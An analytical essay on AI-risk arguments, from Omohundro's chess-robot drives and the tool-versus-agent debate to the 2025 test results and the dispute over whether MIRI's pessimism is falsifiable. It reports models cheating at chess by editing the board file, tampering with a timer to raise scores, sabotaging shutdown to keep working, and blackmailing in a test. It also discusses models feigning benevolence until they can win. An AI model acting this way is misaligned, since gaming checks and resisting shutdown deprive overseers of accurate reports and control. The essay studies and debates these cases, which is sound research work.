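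Yudkowsky warned in his chapter against assuming that an AI would correct its goals because it understood what its makers had meant. The code is the AI, he argued, so there is no separate AI to review the code and return it if it is wrong. A model that understands human values therefore doesn't refute him. A better test is whether a model exploits a faulty signal even when it can predict that its makers would object.

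### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro used the example of a chess-playing robot to try to show that even a harmless goal could lead to harmful behaviour. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and expected them in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009).

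1. The robot has a goal, which is to play and win chess games, and it takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve it.
2. An improvement to its own software would help in every later game, so it will try to improve itself. If its makers put barriers in the way, it will treat them as problems to solve.
3. A change that accidentally altered its goal would spoil every later game, so it will work out exactly what its goal is and protect it.
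4. It can't play while it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off.
5. More space, energy and matter would help it play more chess, so it will try to get them, whoever they belong to.

Omohundro supported the third step with a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it is maximising the expected value of some utility function. For example, someone might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay $100 for each move to a preferred city, after three moves they will be back where they started and $300 poorer. He thought a self-improving AI would remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

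In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the point about switching off to a line his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. He also recalled audience members standing up, red-faced, to object.

The nephew's conclusion follows from simple arithmetic. If the robot would otherwise win ten games a day for the next year, a 1% chance that someone will switch it off today reduces its expected wins by about 36. Giving up one game to protect the switch would therefore be worthwhile. But this reasoning applies only to a program whose goal includes games beyond the current one, which has information about its switch, and which can act on that information. An ordinary chess program meets none of these conditions. It searches only through legal chess moves, so it cannot choose to disable the switch.

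*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objected that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches, so more computing power would only make it better at chess. This is correct and explains why decades of stronger chess computers produced no drives. It is much less reassuring about a program that can execute commands on the computer it runs on. Omohundro's argument should therefore be testable on fairly weak AIs, provided they are placed in a small environment that includes their own off switch.

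#### The counter that goes up by itself

Omohundro also described a different way for a chess robot to fail. If its programmers tell it to maximize its internal count of games won, it can stop playing chess and raise the count directly. He thought programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world.

Muehlhauser and Helm made a similar argument about reinforcement learners in a footnote. They wrote that the learning programs of their day might hijack their own reward, but that their paper was about a more advanced kind of goal system. They added that a program of the existing kind might never become superintelligent because, without a model of itself, it could not protect or improve its own hardware.

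In 2012 the Institute had a prediction that any university laboratory could have tested, and treated it as a side issue. The Institute deserves some credit for passing on the warning. But later cases of AIs gaming their rewards are weak evidence for its main theory, because it had explicitly said that theory was about something else.

### The conditions Armstrong and colleagues found

Armstrong and colleagues doubted only the strong claim that Omohundro's drives were very likely to appear. They found that this claim depended on several assumptions.

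- Either advanced AIs will have different motives from the many people who lack these drives, or those people would develop the drives too if they became superintelligent.
- For an AI, the benefits of becoming a consistent maximiser will outweigh the risks, such as losing values that it failed to write into its utility function.
- AIs with utility functions will be similar enough for general statements to be true of almost all of them. This might happen if their goals are much simpler than human morality.
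- They will have the drives so strongly that they will sacrifice anything else to their goals.

The assumption that an AI would become a maximiser is probably the easiest to doubt. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely repeat a cycle of trades that loses them money each time. An AI about as sensible as people would be under little pressure to remake itself. The pressure would be stronger, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, if competitors were looking for weaknesses to exploit.

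They also noticed that the claim "advanced AIs will maximise a utility function" rules out no behaviour unless someone specifies the kind of function. Any series of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function can be as complicated as you like. For example, a robot that plays three games and then switches itself off maximises a function that gives the highest score for doing exactly that.

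Armstrong and colleagues still thought the argument valuable as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. An engineer could start from it and explain how a particular design would differ. This is a good use of the argument, and fairer than treating it as a forecast. Critics also kept proposing easy ways to avoid the danger, and the people who had warned of it found a flaw every time. Armstrong and colleagues gave this some weight, but it is weaker evidence because the people who found the flaws usually also judged whether they were fatal.

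### Tool or agent?

Omohundro's paper defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. Karnofsky doubted that advanced AI would be like this, and his "default picture" was a tool much like Google Maps. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and if you don't like it you can ask for another. It has no aim of its own that it could advance by tricking you.

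Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool explains it to a person. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, including the quiz-playing program Watson, which could list its top answers with a score for each. He distinguished a tool from an Oracle AI, which he understood as an agent that people had locked in a box and forced to answer questions.

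He also suspected that good behaviour might come with intelligence in practice, because programmers judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. The only way to tell whether Apple's assistant Siri was clever, for example, was to see whether it was helpful. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

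The two views implied different predictions about AI systems built well before superintelligence, though neither side set these out as a test. If Karnofsky was right, there would be very capable programs with no aim beyond answering the question, and developers would usually leave it to people to act on the answers. The Institute's view implied that general ability would come with the pursuit of goals, either because that ability requires goals or because developers find goals useful.

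#### Yudkowsky's answer

Most of Yudkowsky's 2012 reply was about why a tool would be hard to build safely. The instruction "Explain the best plan to the user" is less harmless than it sounds in English, because a program has to choose what to tell the user, and its choice will affect what the user does. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI accurately reports that the disease is incurable and death is near. It has predicted that the patient will lose hope and die sooner, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

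Yudkowsky added that people often couldn't check a tool's advice. If you ask a chess computer why you should move your pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. He concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a Friendly AI.

These are reasonable worries about a very powerful tool, but they imply little about weaker AIs. The part of his reply that applies to weaker AIs was about economics. Karnofsky had said that software normally makes suggestions, and Yudkowsky answered that most of it acts without asking, because asking a human is usually not worth it. A car doesn't ask permission before correcting a skid, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds. Anyone could check this argument by watching what AI companies sold.

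For a while, Karnofsky seemed to be winning the argument. By 2023, ChatGPT and its competitors could discuss almost anything, but they mostly produced text for people to read and showed little sign of having their own aims. The Institute had usually assumed that a general AI would have a central utility function, which gave no one a reason to expect a chatbot.

Companies then turned the same models into agents by letting software carry out the commands the models wrote. By 2026 such agents were doing long programming jobs with little supervision, for much the reason Yudkowsky had given. If a job takes 500 commands and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals alone take more than four hours. Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate the calculation from the action, but reconnecting them took very little code.

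He had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, and replied that this would call for security measures to stop them. That may be good advice, but by offering it he abandoned the idea that AI will stay a tool by default.

The success of agents doesn't prove Omohundro right either. An agent that fixes a program at its user's request is pursuing the user's goal. Omohundro's argument is about further aims the agent might acquire while pursuing that goal, and the smiling-faces example is about unwanted ways it might achieve it.

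### What researchers had measured by 2025

In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested something close to Omohundro's chess robot. Its researchers gave AI models access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. Without any hint to do so, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. In some games, o1-preview edited the file that recorded the position to give itself a winning one. Its cheating worked in 6% of its games.

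The chess result tests the claim about training signals and instructions, because the models "won" by rewriting the board, which the researchers would not have counted as playing chess. It isn't evidence of drives, because rewriting the board is not an attempt by a model to copy itself or stop anyone from switching it off.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at difficult AI research tasks, or about 30%. In one case the model had to make a program run faster and tampered with the timer instead. On a broader set of software tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

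METR also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. This comes close to testing the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. The model recognised what people wanted, as Hibbard expected, but still exploited the score, as Yudkowsky had warned.

Palisade tested self-protection in July 2025. It gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown so it could continue. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that similar behaviour in their own Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared once they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems.

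Omohundro's claim fits both results, because he said only that the drives would appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them, and an instruction might count as doing so. But a model that was unsure which order to follow would behave the same way. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by varying how much work is left when the warning comes. If a model protects itself only as a means to finishing the problems, it should stop resisting once it has solved the last one.

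## Whether the first-try reply made the position unfalsifiable

A pessimist about AI can point to o3's sabotage of its own shutdown as a warning. When another model allows a shutdown, the same pessimist can say that this was to be expected, because a weak AI gains little by resisting and a clever one would hide its intentions. Critics complain that nothing could refute such a view.

The complaint that the position was unfalsifiable is strongest when it is based on the first-try argument that the decisive test is the first use of an AI too powerful to correct. If bad behaviour by weaker AIs supports the warning but good behaviour never counts against it, then nothing people observe before that test can weaken the warning. People could still refute it by building a superintelligence carelessly and surviving, but that would be too dangerous to try deliberately.

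### Barnett's complaint in 2024

On 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy, having moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communications. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that he understood several people at MIRI to put the probability of AI causing human extinction this century above 80%, unless the whole world paused its development. His own estimate was below 20%. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before extinction, so their theories appeared unfalsifiable. He argued that if their model of the world justified so much confidence, it should also predict something that other people could check beforehand.

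Barnett did think AI was a risk. Later in the discussion, he estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction from AI this century and about a 1% chance in the next five years.

Yudkowsky usually answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the route to it. Barnett called this a cop-out, and other readers defended it with examples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, you can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but you can be sure it will beat you.

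The examples show that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, but both rely on experience with a great many similar cases. Physicists know the half-life because they have measured huge numbers of such atoms, and players know that Stockfish wins because it has won so often. Players can also predict that by move thirty, midway through the game, Stockfish will probably be ahead. One reader pointed out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing next month's weather, but that they also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and their work would look suspicious if they didn't. Barnett added that the chess comparison treats humanity and AI as two players in a game that only one can win, which is a large part of what MIRI needed to show.

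Barnett was right to connect the demand for predictions with confidence. Someone who thinks only that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous doesn't need a theory of the years before it arrives, and Barnett agreed with both claims. But someone who puts the risk above 80% is claiming to know how a lot of uncertain things will turn out, and some of them should be settled early.

Another critic pointed out that MIRI's staff seemed to have grown more pessimistic over the years. If something they saw had caused this, seeing the opposite should have made them less pessimistic, so their view had been testable all along. A defender replied that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. That is true, but the defender also listed some observations, such as visible flaws in other people's plans for safe AI, and predicted from them that people would continue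 to lack a clear theory of alignment. This is a real prediction, though many optimists would make it too, because they don't think anyone needs such a theory.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025). The three founded and run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. They began the essay by remarking that their critics think their work will destroy the world. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett recalled that someone had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for cofounding an AI start-up. But he had complained about MIRI's lack of predictions before the company existed, and the merit of the argument doesn't depend on whether the person making it has money at stake.

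Barnett and his co-founders asked Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for an unfriendly superintelligence. They wrote that a theory about present training methods is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

Barnett and colleagues particularly disliked the way Yudkowsky and Soares explained away friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a chatbot's assurances are weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it gave them. They had also written that many different goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a friendly part. Barnett and colleagues replied that you could say much the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be a kindness or a plot to poison everyone, but in their view nobody should take the plot seriously without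 specific evidence.

The comparison is funny and partly fair. If many motives would fit some behaviour, that isn't evidence for any particular one. But you trust the cookies because you know a lot about colleagues, and hardly any of them are poisoners. Nobody has a similar record for minds more powerful than people, and nobody trained your colleague by rewarding every friendly gesture.

#### Alien or human?

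Yudkowsky and Soares offered some evidence in the book's online supplement. They listed six kinds of misbehaviour, including a model blackmailing people in a test, another regularly cheating at programming, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They wrote that these cases looked just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of this behaviour was distinctly human (Hitler was a human being) and also rare.

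Their own "human drives" theory has the weakness that Popper saw in Adler's. Humans have done almost everything, from hiding refugees to running death camps, so a theory that AIs will behave like some human or other rules out very little. S.K., a commenter in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gave an example that is harder to call human, in which GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also argued that human drives would not be very comforting, because people with perfectly human drives became Nazis.

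The essay's main charge also contains a tension. Barnett and colleagues wrote that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is testable and doing badly. They avoid the contradiction by accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting the theory whenever a prediction fails, like Popper's man who says that a black swan isn't really a swan. As support, they point out that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares foresaw how easily developers could make AIs with today's command of language behave in a friendly way. This is a reasonable criticism of how the two have argued, but it doesn't show that every version of their theory is untestable.

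#### Progress by iteration

The essay's most important argument is about the first try itself. Barnett and colleagues saw no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that are too weak to resist people and AIs that can wipe them out. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it couldn't conquer the world. They thought AIs would pass through a similar in-between stage, in which people could find faults and correct them. They noted that OpenAI's models had become far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without anybody discovering a "solution to AI alignment". The company had released its models, seen what went wrong, and patched it.

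This record is evidence against the view that each gain in ability would make AI harder to control. It is weaker evidence about goals, because GPT-1 could hardly understand instructions, and later models obey better partly because they are more capable.

Release and repair is better than laboratory testing at finding rare, random faults. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one job out of 10,000. If its developers test it on 1,000 jobs, they have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the public then gives it a million jobs, the fault will appear about a hundred times, and somebody will probably complain. But the faults that worry Yudkowsky and Soares would not appear at random. An AI that misbehaves only when it expects to win would do all million jobs properly. S.K. cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its AI one version at a time and doesn't notice that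 a version has turned against it, because its researchers can't read the AI's reasoning. The story is fiction and shows only that this could happen, but it illustrates that the iteration argument holds only if people can see the dangerous faults while they can still fix them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compared AIs to dragons. If you try to enslave young dragons, they argued, it hardly matters how fast they grow, since they will roast you once they are fully grown. Barnett and colleagues objected that nobody knows how real dragons would behave, because there aren't any. Slow growth would surely help the keepers if the dragons were aggressive while young, but it would help much less if they behaved well until they were big.

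### A claim can be hard to check and still true

Yudkowsky had already answered the charge of unfalsifiability in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue written in early 2024. The dialogue features a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays its early investors with money from later ones. Everyone who withdrew their money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, so the spokesman says that future investors will too. A sceptic suspects fraud but can't say whether the scheme will collapse within the next two years, so the spokesman calls the suspicion unfalsifiable.

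The sceptic replies that being easier to refute makes a claim more convenient, but not more likely to be true. If you say that a coin always lands heads and I say that it is fair, a single tail refutes you, while no result strictly refutes me. That doesn't give us a reason to believe that coins found in the street always land heads.

Yudkowsky is right about this, and the coin example also shows that evidence can count heavily against a claim without strictly refuting it. Ten heads in a row are certain if your theory is true and have a probability of 1/1,024 if mine is. If we first thought the two theories equally likely, I should now be almost sure that you are right.

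The fraud comparison helps his side less. People suspect a Ponzi scheme because they have seen many and know how hard it is to earn 20% every year. An auditor can also examine the accounts before the money disappears. So the sceptic in the story has a well-tested theory and a safe way to check it, which are the two things the critics want from MIRI.

VojtaKovarik, an alignment researcher, gave a more specific reason why the evidence might be missing. In June 2024 he asked on LessWrong, with AI in mind, when it is wrong to infer that an unfalsifiable claim is false. He considered the claim that pursuing almost any goal hard enough would kill everyone. Researchers would like to test this in a small simulated world, but a world simple enough to test is also simple enough to make safe. It may contain no people, or no resources worth taking. If it does contain people, the programmer can write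 a short rule that detects their deaths and heavily penalizes the AI. The claim could therefore be false in every world researchers can test and still be true in ours.

He concluded only that missing evidence of this kind should not count against the claim, which leaves it no better supported than before. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, took a similar position when he defended the book. He argued that a lack of proof is a fact about the state of the evidence, and is a reason to disbelieve a claim only if we would have proof by now were the claim true. He allowed that it would be fair to criticise a theory that predicted every AI the size of Anthropic's Claude would be obviously sociopathic.

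### Testable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, replied to Barnett that nobody can call a theory unfalsifiable without naming a rival theory. If two theories predict the same observations until some date, nothing seen before then can favour either one. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both expect AIs to become more general, work as agents and mostly behave well for the next five years. If the pessimist's view is untestable during those years, so is the optimist's, and the optimist can't count this against the pessimist.

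One reader objected that falsifiability does not work like this, giving as an example the claims that Jesus will come again and that he won't. His coming tomorrow would refute the second claim, but his not coming tomorrow would refute neither. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects the Second Coming must give it some chance of happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against it.

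The reader was right about strict refutation, and Kokotajlo was right about evidence. "An AI will someday destroy us" has no date, so no number of safe years could refute it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a more definite claim, because surviving a superintelligence built with present methods would refute it. Only everyone's death would refute the opposite claim, that such a superintelligence would leave somebody alive. Of these two claims, living people could therefore see only the pessimists' refuted, but this doesn't help anyone who has to decide before a superintelligence is built.

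Kokotajlo also argued that pessimists had already made better predictions than most people, who did not expect general AI in their lifetimes. This argument works against those people but is a poor answer to Barnett, who also expected general AI in his lifetime.

*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question on LessWrong, makes a different version of the charge. According to the questioner, pessimists have a list of separate routes to extinction, so when somebody closes one route, another appears. Kokotajlo flatly denied this. If the list is fixed, closing a route lowers the total risk. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a total risk of 67%, and closing two reduces it to 49%. The total stays the same only if the pessimist keeps adding new routes, and critics are entitled to object when that happens.

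### Which AIs does the argument cover?

Defenders also reply that the first-try argument is about the point at which AI becomes dangerously powerful, so people shouldn't look for a test of it in today's chatbots. One defender went further, arguing that present models are by-products of the attempt to build a much more capable kind of AI, so evidence that they are harmless shows only that they aren't that kind yet.

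This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must also disregard bad behaviour in present models. People on MIRI's side don't. Duncan Sabien, who shares the book's position, wrote that MIRI's predictions about misalignment in models at their current level were "being borne out", citing deception, hacking and brittle proxies. Yudkowsky and Soares drew up their list of six for much the same purpose. If misbehaviour at this level confirms a prediction, good behaviour must count at least a little against it.

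How much credit MIRI deserves for the prediction is a separate question. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that researchers had seen programs exploit their rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a target but lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Since specialists of every opinion already knew about such failures, more examples provide little evidence for MIRI's theory over its rivals.

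In his 2024 dialogue, Yudkowsky suggested a rough sequence of five stages, which shows how hard it can be to pin the pessimists down.

1. Models are compliant and too simple to think seriously about wiping anyone out.
2. Models sometimes talk about it, without meaning much by it, and their makers train them to stop talking.
3. Models have more coherent goals, but training can still remove some of them, or at least the talk of them.
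4. Models know what their makers want to see, and show it to them.
5. Models calculate that they will win, and act.

Each stage is plausible, but a model that threatens people fits stage 2 or 3, while a polite one fits stage 1, a later part of stage 2, or stage 4. Unless someone says beforehand which stage a model is in, the sequence is consistent with anything the model might do, except prove trustworthy after it could have won. Yudkowsky could make the sequence testable by tying the stages to abilities that researchers can measure, for example by saying that models enter stage 4 once they can reliably tell a test from real use.

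### What good behaviour should do to a pessimist

A small calculation shows how much of the charge survives. Suppose you begin with even odds between pessimism and optimism about AI's goals. You think a weak model would behave well with a probability of 0.90 if the pessimists are right and 0.95 if the optimists are right. You then test one, and it behaves well. The probability of pessimism becomes

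(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The probability has hardly moved. If the model had behaved badly, the probability would have risen to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.025), or 67%. The table compares this result with those from two other sets of assumptions.

| Chance of good behaviour if pessimists are right | If optimists are right | Pessimism after good behaviour | Pessimism after bad behaviour |
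|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |

The updates in the first row are consistent, though they can look like the double standard that critics complain about. Bad behaviour raises your confidence that the pessimists are right by about 17 percentage points, while good behaviour lowers it by only about one. Good behaviour was likely whether or not the pessimists were right, so you learn little from it, but bad behaviour was twice as likely if they were right. When you weight each change by how likely you thought that result was, the rise and fall cancel out exactly.

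If bad behaviour is evidence for pessimism, good behaviour must be evidence against it, because pessimists who think bad behaviour more likely than optimists do must think good behaviour less likely. Each good result may be only weak evidence, but the results add up. In the first row, thirteen independent good results slightly outweigh one bad one.

Barnett and colleagues pointed out that millions of people talk to AIs every day without catching them in a plot. But conversations with the same model are far from independent evidence. If a model is pretending, it will pretend in all of them, so a million polite answers from it are much closer to one observation than to a million. A new model trained differently would provide more evidence.

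The calculation also shows that the charge of unfalsifiability is strongest where the Institute gave no estimate in advance. It warned early on that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence, but never said whether weak models would behave well 90% of the time or 50%. Someone who chooses the figure afterwards can use 0.90 when a model behaves well and lose almost no confidence in the position, then use 0.50 when a model misbehaves and become 91% sure of it. Optimists can also protect their view after the fact by deciding that each failure was rare, human in origin, or caused by an artificial test.

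### How physicists ruled out burning the sky

The fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere shows what it takes to settle such a question by calculation. In 1946 the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against it in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. (The first bombs had already exploded by then, but physicists had worked on the problem beforehand.)

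The danger was that nitrogen nuclei in the hot air might fuse and release enough energy to make the nitrogen around them fuse as well. For the reaction to spread, the air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Konopinski and colleagues compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than it probably does, and the air still lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. None of the bombs then under consideration could make enough air nearly that hot. The three physicists nevertheless called for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

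They could do this because they knew that energy is conserved and had a well-tested theory of how hot matter radiates. The answer depended on a ratio, with danger beginning below one, so anyone who disagreed could say which number was wrong.

The pessimistic assumption about nitrogen was also important. Konopinski and colleagues needed only a reaction rate that was certain to be too high, not an accurate one. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had much the same physics, but they relied on a best estimate of its yield, which was far too low.

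AI has no equivalent of this calculation. Nobody knows of a quantity like energy that limits how far an AI's behaviour can change as it becomes more capable, and nobody has a worst-case figure for how often a safety method that works on one model will fail on the next. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Barnett and colleagues can therefore calculate whether everyone will die or patching will keep working. The physicists did calculate a reassuring safety margin, though, and a company that wants to build superintelligence needs one more than the people asking it to stop do.

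### Observations that would separate the two views

Cosmos Institute's more recent *Not Even Wrong* criticises "P(doom)", the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe. It asks what outcome would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong. One answer is that outcomes can at least favour one forecaster over another. If people built a superintelligence and survived, someone who had said 10% would have given that result a probability of 90%, and someone who had said 95% would have given it 5%, so the result would favour the optimist by 18 to 1. But the essay is right that nobody can make this comparison in time, and it sensibly suggests working on smaller claims that can fail.

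Several of the tests below come from its list, and the others from the dispute about iteration. The expectations are what each side's arguments seem to imply, and neither side has formally agreed to them.

| Safe test | If the pessimists are right | If the optimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models that suspect a test with models that think the situation is real | The gap grows with ability | The gap stays small |
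| Apply one generation's safety fixes to the next | They often fail without warning | They mostly work, and failures are visible |
| Train a model to misbehave at one task, then try others | The misbehaviour spreads in unexpected ways | It stays put or spreads predictably |
| Forecast a model's choices in new situations from its training | Forecasts get worse as models improve | Forecasts stay accurate |
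| Hide a goal in a model and ask another team to find it | More capable models defeat the search | The search keeps up |

The fourth test bears on a theoretical dispute in the Mechanize essay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which "trained" humans to have children and got a species that invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution could adjust only genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so developers should get more or less what they train for. They compared training to raising a child in a society where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest, where the child will very probably think so too. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers may be able to change every connection, but they decide how using a fairly simple score, often chosen because it seemed to work. Careful forecasts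 of what trained models will do would settle more of the dispute than further comparisons with children or genes.

No single result would be decisive, because an AI might pass all five tests and still turn on people once it could win. But if the gap in the first row stayed small through several large jumps in ability, a pessimist who had made a numerical prediction of the gap beforehand would have to become less pessimistic.

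Few people have given such numbers. Yudkowsky's clearest commitments are still the outcomes he ruled out in 2008, which were mostly about takeoff. One critic, to whom Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied, described trying and failing to agree on a bet with Soares. The critic recalled that Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher, had obtained little more from Yudkowsky than a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one on the speed of progress but is not evidence about goals.

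Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would make the same complaint about him, and Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had published detailed forecasts for the next several years. Kokotajlo's views are close to MIRI's, though less extreme, so pessimism doesn't prevent people from making testable predictions. Barnett and colleagues predict that people will be able to spot and correct the faults of moderately powerful AIs, but they don't say in their essay how many missed faults, or how serious a fault, would change their minds.
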